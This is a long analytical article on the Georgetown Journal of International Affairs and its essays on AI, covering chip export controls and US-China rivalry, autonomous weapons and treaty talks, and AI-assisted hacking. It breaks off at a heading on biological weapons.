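# The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs and its coverage of AI geopolitics and governance

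## The journal, how it chooses its articles, and how much it has published on AI

The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (GJIA) is a student-run journal of foreign policy and world politics at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its print edition is an annual peer-reviewed volume on a single theme. The online edition publishes shorter policy essays and interviews, most of them by or with academics and practitioners from outside the student staff. Subjects range from the Arctic Council to malaria in the Amazon, and artificial intelligence is a small part of the journal's coverage.

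GJIA dates from 1998, and its first issue appeared in the spring of 2000. According to its recruitment page, *Join Us*, the journal has a staff of about 100 undergraduates and graduate students and is distributed through more than 300 outlets in the United States and in 18 countries. Students manage every stage of publication, according to its *About the Journal* page. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported in 2013 that the journal's money came directly from the dean's office of the School of Foreign Service.

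Catalogues list different publishers for the print edition, mostly because the publisher has changed. One library record of the *Georgetown journal of international affairs* credits the first issue to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Powerbase, a wiki that cites the journal's own website as of December 2014, dates a partnership with Georgetown University Press to that year. Johns Hopkins University Press publishes the journal now. A library record for the journal's run on the academic archive JSTOR names Georgetown University Press for everything from volume 1 (2000) to volume 19 (2018). That can't be right for the early volumes if the partnership began in 2014, so the record probably gives whichever publisher held the title when the run ended. EBSCO's 2024 listing names Johns Hopkins for issues going back to 2021, but it too may apply a later publisher's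 name to earlier issues. Johns Hopkins probably took over between 2018 and 2021. One college bookstore still lists an issue under Tom Hoffecker's name, with Georgetown University Press as its publisher.

The description "annual" also needs qualifying, because GJIA came out twice a year for most of its life. EBSCO lists two issues for each year from 2021 to 2023 and one for 2024.

The younger online edition began in 2011 with Georgetown students writing analytical essays on current events, according to the journal's *History of the Journal* page. One of its editors described that early version to The Hoya as "a small blog with staff writers". The editors then turned to outside experts, and by late 2013 they were posting two to five new pieces a week. The pace has since dropped. The journal published 77 online articles in 2024, or about three every two weeks, according to its review of that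 year.

### Two routes to publication

Print articles and online essays go through quite different processes, and every AI essay discussed in later sections comes from the online edition.

For the print edition, the editors announce a theme and invite articles that fit it. Under the current *Submission Guidelines*, articles should be original, run 2,500 to 3,000 words, and use Chicago-style endnotes. They must not draw substantially on anything already published. The journal describes the print volume as peer-reviewed, which normally means that outside specialists have read and criticised each article. The guidelines don't specify who the reviewers are, how many read each article, or whether they know the author's name.

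The editors solicit most articles for the online edition directly from academics and practitioners, at Georgetown and elsewhere, and take a limited number of unsolicited ones through the year. Online articles have tighter limits, with 1,600 to 1,800 words, a two- or three-sentence abstract, and hyperlinks in place of formal citations. The guidelines for the 2025 print cycle set the online limit at 1,200 to 1,600 words. An author who hears nothing within ten days should assume rejection. The guidelines speak of accepting a submission "for review and potential publication" but mention no outside referees for online work, which suggests that the editors review submissions themselves.

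Those editors are students, and many are early in their studies. The *Science & Technology* section carries most of the AI essays, and its page lists two section editors and five editorial assistants, all in the classes of 2027 to 2029.

The main strength of an online GJIA essay is usually its author's expertise. Most GJIA authors hold a doctorate in their field, according to the guidelines, and the editors otherwise look for people with direct experience of an issue, particularly in policymaking. The guidelines also rule out "undocumented opinion pieces", so readers can generally follow a link to check the basis for a claim. However, a student editor who has invited a specialist to write on chip exports or pathogen research is not well placed to correct the specialist's technical claims. At 1,800 words, an essay also has room for an argument and a few supporting points, but little for methods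 or a fair account of the opposing view.

It seems reasonable to read an online essay roughly as one would read a signed opinion article by someone who knows the field. It is good evidence of what an informed person argued at a given date, but much weaker evidence for a disputed fact, which is better checked in the sources the essay links to. The recruitment page calls GJIA as a whole "peer-reviewed", but anyone who cites an online essay as a peer-reviewed article is claiming a check that the guidelines do not describe.

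### How much of it is about AI

The journal's website sorts articles into sections, adds subject tags, and shows a running total for each. The tag "Artificial Intelligence & Automation" covered 15 articles in July 2026. The broader tag "Technology" covered 120 in October 2026, while the Science & Technology section held 88 in August 2026 and the Conflict & Security section held 172 in June 2026. The oldest article under the AI tag dates from May 2018, so the tag has averaged a little under two articles a year. At its 2024 rate, the journal publishes 15 articles in about ten weeks.

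The tag is a rough measure because it includes some articles that are mainly about other subjects and misses some that are about AI. Three of its five oldest articles are 2018 pieces that may mention AI but are mainly about something else: an interview with Catherine Novelli on energy policy, an interview with the former CIA officer Ned Price on national security, and an essay on science diplomacy under populist governments.

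The tag for artificial intelligence also leaves out at least one essay on the subject. *Now is the Time for Transatlantic Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2021, appears in the Science & Technology listing for that year but not under the tag, where the articles run in date order and skip from a March 2020 essay on surveillance to a November 2021 essay on autonomous weapons. This suggests that the editors apply tags by hand and not very consistently.

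Another estimate comes from taking three runs of ten consecutive articles in Science & Technology and counting those whose title or opening makes AI the main subject. There is one in the run from late February to August 2021, one in the run from February 2022 to May 2023, on watermarks (hidden signals that let software recognise AI-generated content), and two in the run from April 2025 to June 2026. The same proportion, four in thirty, would give about a dozen across all 88 articles. The sample is small and "main subject" is a loose judgement, but the result is close to the tag's 15, which is some reassurance that the tag's count is not wildly wrong.

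As of June 2026, none of the ten latest articles in the Conflict & Security section was about AI. The section covered Iran, Venezuela's neighbours, undersea cables and the Arctic that year. The essay on autonomous weapons is in Science & Technology instead.

The totals cover only articles on GJIA's current website, so they may undercount the early years. GJIA had moved its online edition to that site by 2019, but the transfer of more than 900 older articles is still under way, according to the journal's history page. If many are still missing, the counts are a poor guide to what GJIA published on AI between 2011 and 2018. That is probably not a large loss for this subject, since AI took up far less of foreign policy debate in those years.

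The table below lists ten online essays mainly about AI and five on related subjects such as chips, surveillance and cloud computing. Two of the AI essays have no date on the journal's website. They were probably published in 2024, because the journal's review of that year lists AI among its key topics and none of the dated AI essays in the table is from that year.

| Date | Essay | Subject | Place of AI |
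|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2020 | *The Ever-Increasing Surveillance State* | How Chinese authorities track people | Neighbouring |
| 25 February 2021 | *Stemming the Flow* | China's export of "digital authoritarianism" | Neighbouring |
| 13 July 2021 | *Now is the Time for Transatlantic Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* | American and European approaches to AI policy | Main subject |
| 22 November 2021 | *Swords and Shields* | Autonomous weapons and the balance between attack and defence | Main subject |
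| 17 February 2022 | *Where the U.S. Chips Fall* | Weak points in the semiconductor industry | Neighbouring |
| 20 January 2023 | *A Technological Fix* | Foreign governments' purchases of Chinese public security systems | Neighbouring |
| 24 May 2023 | *Should the United States or the European Union Follow China's Lead …?* | Whether to make watermarks compulsory in AI-generated content | Main subject |
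| 28 June 2023 | *Revolutionizing Healthcare* | ChatGPT in medicine | Main subject |
| 16 August 2023 | *GPTs, Software Engineering, and a New Age of Hacking* | Language models, programming and cyberattacks | Main subject |
| Probably 2024 | *War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Conflict* | AI in warfare | Main subject |
| Probably 2024 | *The Role of AI in Developing Resilient Supply Chains* | AI in trade and logistics | Main subject |
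| 16 April 2025 | *AI's Energy Demands and Nuclear's Uncertain Future* | Nuclear power for data centres | Main subject |
| 18 November 2025 | *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* | American leadership in AI and export controls | Main subject |
| 17 March 2026 | *A Tool for Security?* | Reliance on American cloud companies in European border control | Neighbouring |
| 27 August 2026 | *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* | Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to develop | Main subject |

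The list gives a minimum count of the journal's AI articles. Ten of the 15 articles under the AI tag are newer than the autonomous weapons essay, and the table has seven main-subject essays from that period (excluding the one on biological weapons, which appeared after the July count). So at least three tagged articles are either among the neighbouring essays or missing from the table. The Science & Technology page also promotes an essay on South Korea's defences against North Korean cyberattacks that use AI, which would be another neighbouring essay.

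Three of the ten main-subject essays appeared within twelve weeks in the middle of 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two of those three have a GPT product in the title. Later essays move toward energy, national competition and weapons. The most recent, on biological weapons, was the only one about AI among the ten latest articles on the site in September 2026. The energy essay seems to have held the editors' interest longest, since it was still one of three editors' picks on the journal's home page in April 2026, a year after it appeared.

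### Print volumes, interviews and the podcast

No recent print edition has had AI as its theme. The closest is the 24th, published in 2023 in two volumes. According to the launch invitation, the second volume was titled *The World In-Formation* and covered the challenges and opportunities of the digital age. The journal describes the 25th, *Limits Reimagined*, as covering upheaval in technology, economies and ecosystems, among other things. The call for the 26th, *Global Gaps*, included one sentence on AI, a complaint that governments and companies had not yet begun to cooperate on frameworks for regulating it. The 27th is about what states and peoples can learn from one another. For the 28th, *Polycrisis*, due in June 2027, the editors list AI among compounding troubles that also include climate change, pandemics and war.

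The themes show that the editors have treated AI as one topic among others when setting the agenda for print, but they are a weak guide to what each volume contains. A volume on the digital age could easily include several articles on AI, and a volume on global gaps could include one. The editors have given a technology subject more room before. An older description of the journal, from when it was published twice a year, mentions an annual "Cyber Edition" in addition to the regular issues.

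Interviews add little to the journal's AI coverage. Two from 2018, with Novelli and Price, carry the AI tag. A September 2024 interview with Mohamed Zayani and Joe F. Khalil about their book on the "digital double bind" covers digital change in general.

Student editors host the journal's podcast, *37th & The World*, which had reached 75 episodes by May 2026. None of the 24 most recent episodes has AI as its announced subject. The closest is an interview with Justin Fanelli on how the U.S. Navy adopts new technologies. Five others cover China or U.S.-China relations, and their descriptions mention Taiwan, Tibet, protest, climate policy and diplomacy, but not chips or AI.

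## Essays on chips, export controls and the rivalry between the United States and China

GJIA's main essay on the AI rivalry with China is Christian Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* (18 November 2025). Chung is a former US intelligence officer who is now writing a doctorate at Princeton on technology competition. He wants Washington to combine its separate limits on chip sales into one strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. Much of what he proposed can now be checked against events in the year since.

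### How the controls work

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or allow it only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls discussed in this section. One of its tools is the Entity List, a blacklist of companies and institutions that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A single update under President Biden added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

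A ban on sales to the Chinese military alone achieves little when any civilian company may be supplying it. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* traces this problem to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making the best commercial AI technology available to the armed forces. In October 2022 BIS therefore began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, based on the chips' performance.

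American companies design most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. BIS controls them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. Without the rule, the United States could do little about chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

### Chung's argument and his proposals

Advanced AI also needs talent, data, algorithms and energy, but Chung puts chips first because China cannot yet make good ones in large numbers. By his count, the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, and together with the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea it controls nearly every critical step in producing them. He thinks the main goal of American policy should be to preserve that gap in production.

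Chung sees several weaknesses in the controls. Smugglers run a black market in banned chips, and a compliance failure at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC let Huawei obtain millions of advanced ones. Civilian buyers pass goods on to the Chinese military. Nvidia's legal sales in China add to the country's computing power and help hide the illegal trade. A president can also give up the controls in negotiations. Shortly before the essay appeared, the Trump administration had suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths in return. Chung considers this a bad trade because China can keep building its own control system during the pause while new front companies appear.

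His remedy has three parts: compete (sell American AI abroad and invest at home), counter (tighten the controls) and cooperate (with allies and with industry). These headings could hold almost any policy. The concrete proposals under them are more useful:

- American cloud companies should rent computing power to Chinese customers, and renting should replace the sale of chips as the main way of serving that market.
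- The United States should ban the sale to anyone in China of older "immersion" lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon, if they can make chips below 20 nanometres.
- Intelligence officers should work inside BIS and look for front companies and smuggling hubs before violations come to light.
- The United States and its allies should set up a new version of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls during the Cold War.

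### Does renting give away what the chip ban withholds?

Chung argues for renting chips rather than selling them because a rented chip stays with its American owner, who can cut the customer off. A Chinese data centre that buys a chip can use it for weapons or surveillance, and the seller cannot stop it.

The chip ban is meant to withhold computing power, but Chinese labs can still get it by renting chips. A lab that rents ten thousand chips for three months can train the same model as a lab that owns them. When training ends, it can copy home the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and keep them even if its rental account is later closed.

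The power to cut off access is more useful against the everyday running of a model. A surveillance system that serves thousands of police officers from rented chips would stop, or at least shrink, if it lost access to those chips. Chung's proposal therefore offers some protection in a crisis, but little against his main worry, that China will catch up at the frontier.

A cloud company could in principle refuse large training runs by Chinese labs, but it would need to know who its customers were. Chung cites reports that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company barred from buying Nvidia's chips, and parts of Shenzhen University used intermediaries to access restricted chips through Amazon's cloud. He thinks this shows that renting is workable and that the United States urgently needs to formalise it. The reports seem at least as good evidence that cloud companies can't always tell who is renting.

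A lease with an off switch does look like the more cautious option if the realistic alternative is selling. Weeks after the essay appeared, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that this policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so helps it build better frontier models.

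### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS did not treat providing computing power through the cloud as an export, so renting it was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Chinese companies made full use of it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how these companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

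BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The licence attaches to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

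"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which is enough for experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS combines the capacity of data centres that work together. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

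The rule therefore closes the channel that Chung wanted to make the main one, or at least requires a licence for it, which he might accept. It also leaves a gap that fits his proposal, because it covers chips that leave the United States and seems largely not to cover an American company renting out chips on American soil. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on remote access without abandoning it. The Remote Access Security Act, which Chung supported, would bring that kind of rental under export control. The House has passed a remote-access bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it is not yet law.

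It is too early to say whether the rule will slow Chinese AI training. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm also expects that Chinese labs may move training home and use overseas data centres to run finished models. Beijing warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

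### Smuggling, and whether more intelligence would help

Chung was right that smuggling was a serious problem, and he may have understated it. AIAIAI.FYI also gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips. The estimate is from a single firm and smuggled goods are hard to count, but even a fraction of that number would matter to a country that Chung credits with a tenth of the American stock. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

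The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's former head helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

Megaspeed is also a good test of Chung's plan to put intelligence officers inside BIS. According to the government's chronology, reported by ABC News, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. Yet in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the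 Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

If that is what happened, BIS knew enough to act and the obstacle was political. More analysts would not have removed that obstacle, though they might well help find the next case like Megaspeed sooner. This case fits Chung's worry about trade bargaining better than his worry about missing intelligence.

The rule's authorship supports the same conclusion. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. When the rule came out, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

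### Older machines and the argument about self-sufficiency

The lithography proposal has the clearest supporting evidence. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot buy them. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light, which draws coarser lines, but a factory can get finer features by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and causes more defects. When Chung wrote, China could buy older immersion machines as long as it did not use them for chips at 14 nanometres or below.

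That condition is hard to enforce once a machine is in a Chinese factory. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the result. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and the chip was well beyond the limit that the controls were meant to impose. A ban on the machines themselves would be simpler to enforce.

It would also come late, since SMIC already has the machines it used for that chip. The companies that make immersion machines are Dutch and Japanese, so the United States needs their governments to agree or has to force them to comply. Senators have introduced a bill that would compel allies to match American restrictions, according to ABC News. This is probably the MATCH Act, which American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists as pending, along with the Chip Security Act.

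Critics think the export controls defeat their own purpose. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips and tools have to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese suppliers customers and practice they used to lack. American suppliers also lose revenue they would have spent on research. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* warns that the controls will cripple American makers of chip manufacturing equipment. It cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the American companies whose technology the controls are supposed to protect.

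Chung replies that Beijing would almost certainly pursue self-sufficiency anyway. The dates support him, since China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, long before the controls of October 2022. But this shows only that China wanted its own chip industry, whereas the critics' point is about how quickly it would build one. Chinese labs had little reason to put up with Huawei's chips in 2021, when they were free to buy from Nvidia, and they have much more reason now. Chung also says that chip sales help fund China's domestic programmes, which is odd because the buyer's money goes to Nvidia.

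The controls probably increase demand for Chinese chips while also making those chips harder to produce. In 2026, Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips abroad and smugglers still found buyers, which suggests that good Chinese chips were not plentiful. Four years of controls had not produced self-sufficiency, though the critics could still turn out to be right about the 2030s.

### Do CoCom's lessons carry over?

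CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from around 1950 to 1994. Its members, which included most NATO countries and Japan, agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Chung credits it with slowing Soviet access to technology through quiet work that drew on intelligence. His new version would begin with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, then add the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia.

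He concedes that China presents "fundamentally different challenges" but doesn't discuss them, although they matter a great deal here. CoCom's members lost little by restricting exports to the Soviet Union because they traded little with it, but China is one of the largest markets for the companies that a new committee would have to restrain. The members also faced a Soviet army in the middle of Europe, whereas a Dutch minister in 2026 has to explain to a Dutch company why it should give up sales to protect an American lead in AI.

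Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, similarly argues in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that allies must believe new controls serve their own security. He adds that many would first need new legal powers, because the existing international control regimes do not cover such measures. Chung recognizes part of this difficulty when he warns that allies will hesitate to share intelligence if Washington might use it to get a trade deal for itself.

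Events since then have made Chung's coalition harder to build. The November 2026 rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, two of his proposed partners. Their inclusion is understandable, given where Megaspeed operated. A narrower lesson from CoCom still seems to apply, which is that a control works only if every major supplier applies it. That is a good reason to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese first, and perhaps to leave the full committee for later.

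### Where Chinese models stand

The United States' tenfold lead in chips has not given it a comparable lead in AI. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the strongest models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese. Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026).

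Rented and smuggled chips explain part of the Chinese performance, which supports Chung's case for closing the leaks. But chips may also matter less than he thinks, and a lab with good researchers may be able to make up much of the difference. Readers can't decide between these views from the essay, because Chung never says how large a lead in models would count as success. He complains that existing controls have "unclear objectives", but his own target is a gap in chip production, and it isn't obvious how many months of lead in AI that gap would produce.

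### Four earlier essays

GJIA had published on these subjects for more than five years before Chung, and two of the earlier essays share his starting point. *Stemming the Flow* (2021) argues that Chinese companies perfect their surveillance technology by helping the party-state monitor its own people, then sell it to authoritarian governments and fragile democracies as part of a strategy by Beijing. One example is iFlytek, which worked with the authorities in Xinjiang and also appears in Chung's essay as a renter of American chips. The essay recommends that Washington adopt a comprehensive strategy in response.

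*Where the U.S. Chips Fall* (2022) came out during the pandemic chip shortage, when American manufacturers' stocks of key chips had fallen from forty days' supply to less than five. It urges Congress to relieve the shortage and Washington to confront China's pursuit of technological dominance, which it calls the greatest threat to the industry. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act that August. Companies have since announced over $540 billion of semiconductor investment in the United States, according to an industry figure in CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, though not all of the announced factories have been finished. The essay appeared eight months before the October 2022 export controls, and its emphasis on supply and resilience reflects a debate that did not yet centre on denying chips to China.

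In *The Ever-Increasing Surveillance State* (2020), John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, describes how Chinese officials followed a passenger with coronavirus through Nanjing's subway, and how the same kind of system tracks Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang. He writes that the United States government has much the same tools, and that police in Chicago and Detroit have used facial recognition. For Palfrey, the main difference between the two countries is the civil liberties that people can rely on. He asks states, including the United States, to regulate their own collection of personal data.

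Bulelani Jili, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, disputes part of the argument in *Stemming the Flow*. Jili's *A Technological Fix* (2023) argues that African governments buy Chinese public security systems mostly for local reasons. The systems are affordable, and officials want to be seen doing something about crime and terrorism. Nairobi installed 1,800 high-definition cameras. Huawei claimed a 46 percent fall in crime in the areas they covered, while police reports showed smaller reductions. Jili finds no African case study that convincingly shows that Beijing and the companies coordinate to spread surveillance, but worries about hidden backdoors and about governments that are unaccountable for how they use the data.

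Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) later found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese facial recognition after unrest at home, which fits Jili's emphasis on the buyers. That demand would exist whether or not Beijing had a plan, so *Stemming the Flow* may be right that these exports make autocracies more capable, even if it overstates the strategy behind them.

Jili offers Washington no list of recommendations. Neither Jili nor Palfrey rejects outright the idea of a race between the United States and China, but their arguments don't depend on it. Palfrey asks what any state should be allowed to do to the people it watches, and an American victory over China would not answer that question. Chung assumes the race without arguing for it.

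## Essays on autonomous weapons, AI in war, hacking and biological weapons

### Do autonomous weapons favour attack or defence?

Much of the argument over chips rests on the belief that AI will matter in war. Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* (2021) discusses whether AI would help the attacker or the defender. Kallenborn, a national security consultant who studies drones, published the essay three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

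The offense-defense balance is whether the technology available at a given time makes attacking or defending easier. The idea comes from international relations and military strategy, where scholars use it to judge how likely states are to fight, according to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A state that fears an attack has a reason to strike first when attacking is easier, but can more safely wait when defending is easier.

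An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without a person controlling each step. Kallenborn argues that autonomy has no single effect on the balance because it is a reduction in human control rather than a type of weapon, and engineers can apply it to a mine, a missile or a supply truck. The effect depends on which of these uses turn out to matter, whether the machines work in combat, and what they cost.

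Drone swarms are his clearest example on the attacker's side. An air defence battery has a limited number of missiles. If a few hundred cheap drones fly at it, the crew must use up missiles on them or lose its radars, and either way the expensive piloted aircraft that follow are safer. He adds that AI can improve the defences too, and that the threat of swarms is already driving this.

His best example of an advantage for the defender is about reliability. A weapon that recognises tanks by camera has learned from pictures, and it may fail when the tank stands in fog or behind a tree. The attacker has to send its machines into places the training pictures may not cover, and the defender can prepare the ground to confuse them. His example from combat is weaker. Russia sent an unmanned vehicle, the Uran-9, to Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. But it also had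 unreliable suspension and a short radio range, which are faults of a bad remote-controlled vehicle and little evidence about autonomy.

The essay gives more considerations on each side but doesn't weigh them against each other. For instance, fixed defensive weapons should be cheap, but a government that risks fewer soldiers may start wars more readily. Leaving the question open was reasonable in 2021. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) had also left it open.

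Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since been mixed. Milley and Schmidt, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of Google, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Russian units were under constant observation. This seems to favour the defender on the ground, because being watched most hurts an army that has to gather troops and vehicles before an assault. But the attacker has gained an advantage far behind the front. Ukraine has reportedly fitted long-range drones with AI that identifies terrain and targets, and has used them to hit Russian refineries, according to a later GJIA essay, Kristian Humble's *War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Conflict*. Since taking ground has become harder while destroying distant targets has become easier, a single balance between attack and defence may be the wrong measure for this war.

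Enemy interference may also push armies toward autonomy, even where autonomous machines make mistakes. Milley and Schmidt describe both armies' communications in the war as prone to disruption. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which is a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone.

### The missing treaty

Humble, who teaches international law at the University of Greenwich, compares the spread of AI weapons to the nuclear arms race and argues that international law has not kept up. He wants a new legal framework that guarantees "meaningful human control" and stops machines from selecting military targets on their own. His essay is one of a handful featured on the journal's website and probably dates from July 2024, judging by the file path of its lead image.

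Any such rule needs a definition of autonomous weapons, and the two main ones that Humble quotes differ widely. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems with a human level of understanding, which no existing weapon clearly has. The US Department of Defense applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and armies have had such weapons for decades.

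The essay has this problem too. Humble calls Israel's Iron Dome, which has been shooting down rockets since 2011, an automated weapon, yet finds no evidence that anyone has used an autonomous weapon in conflict. Humble presumably means that people still supervise Iron Dome. Activists dispute the claim that no autonomous weapon has been used, saying that drones able to strike independently have already been used in combat in a few places, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

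A rule about who selects the target could also miss some of the most consequential uses of AI. Israel's Lavender system identified 37,000 people in Gaza as Hamas targets, according to Humble, but it did not fire at them. The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence at war* (2024) argues that such AI targeting can drive a whole military strategy by encouraging biased decisions. An officer who approves names from a long list is formally in control but may have very little influence over who is targeted.

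The legal gap is narrower than the essay suggests. Most states agree that existing law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, already governs military AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. Humble accepts that general rules such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians apply to drones, so his complaint is that they are too general. He also cites Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as a rule on privacy, but that article is about equality before the law, and privacy is in Article 17.

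Humble looks to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, to fill the gap. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). An expert group is to report in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

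The convention works by consensus, which explains most of the vagueness. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Some supporters of rules softened their positions in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

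If Kallenborn is right that autonomy helps attackers in some uses and defenders in others, opposition from such a mixed group is unsurprising. Israel has Iron Dome, and South Korea has an automated gun system on its northern border, so a broad ban could take away defences they already rely on. A rule limited to certain uses, such as hunting people, might win support from more of these countries.

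Russia's veto makes a strict treaty by 2028 unlikely. The states that want one could write it among themselves, as others did with the 1997 landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that one.

### A forecast about hacking

*GPTs, Software Engineering, and a New Age of Hacking* (2023) argues that language models give neither attackers nor defenders of software an advantage, because both have the same tools. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, and Angela Wu, then a graduate student there, distinguish shallow bugs, which are common mistakes that take a few lines to repair, from deep bugs, which come from unexpected interactions between parts of a system. They argue that language models can spot shallow bugs because their training data contains many examples, but do not make deep ones easier to find. They conclude that policymakers "would do well to turn their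 attention elsewhere".

This still looked reasonable when DFRLab (2024) found that language models did not appear to beat existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. By mid-November 2026, however, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). AI has also helped find deep flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. A model working with one researcher found the weakness in the design's mathematics.

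The forecast of an even race between attackers and defenders has held up better. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, although a constant share still means more attacks as the number of flaws grows. *Deception and Detection*, in the journal International Security, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later. One reason for the delay is that defenders have to repair a flaw after finding it, which Waldo and Wu treat as the easy part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, with 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to software maintainers.

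### Tacit knowledge and biological weapons

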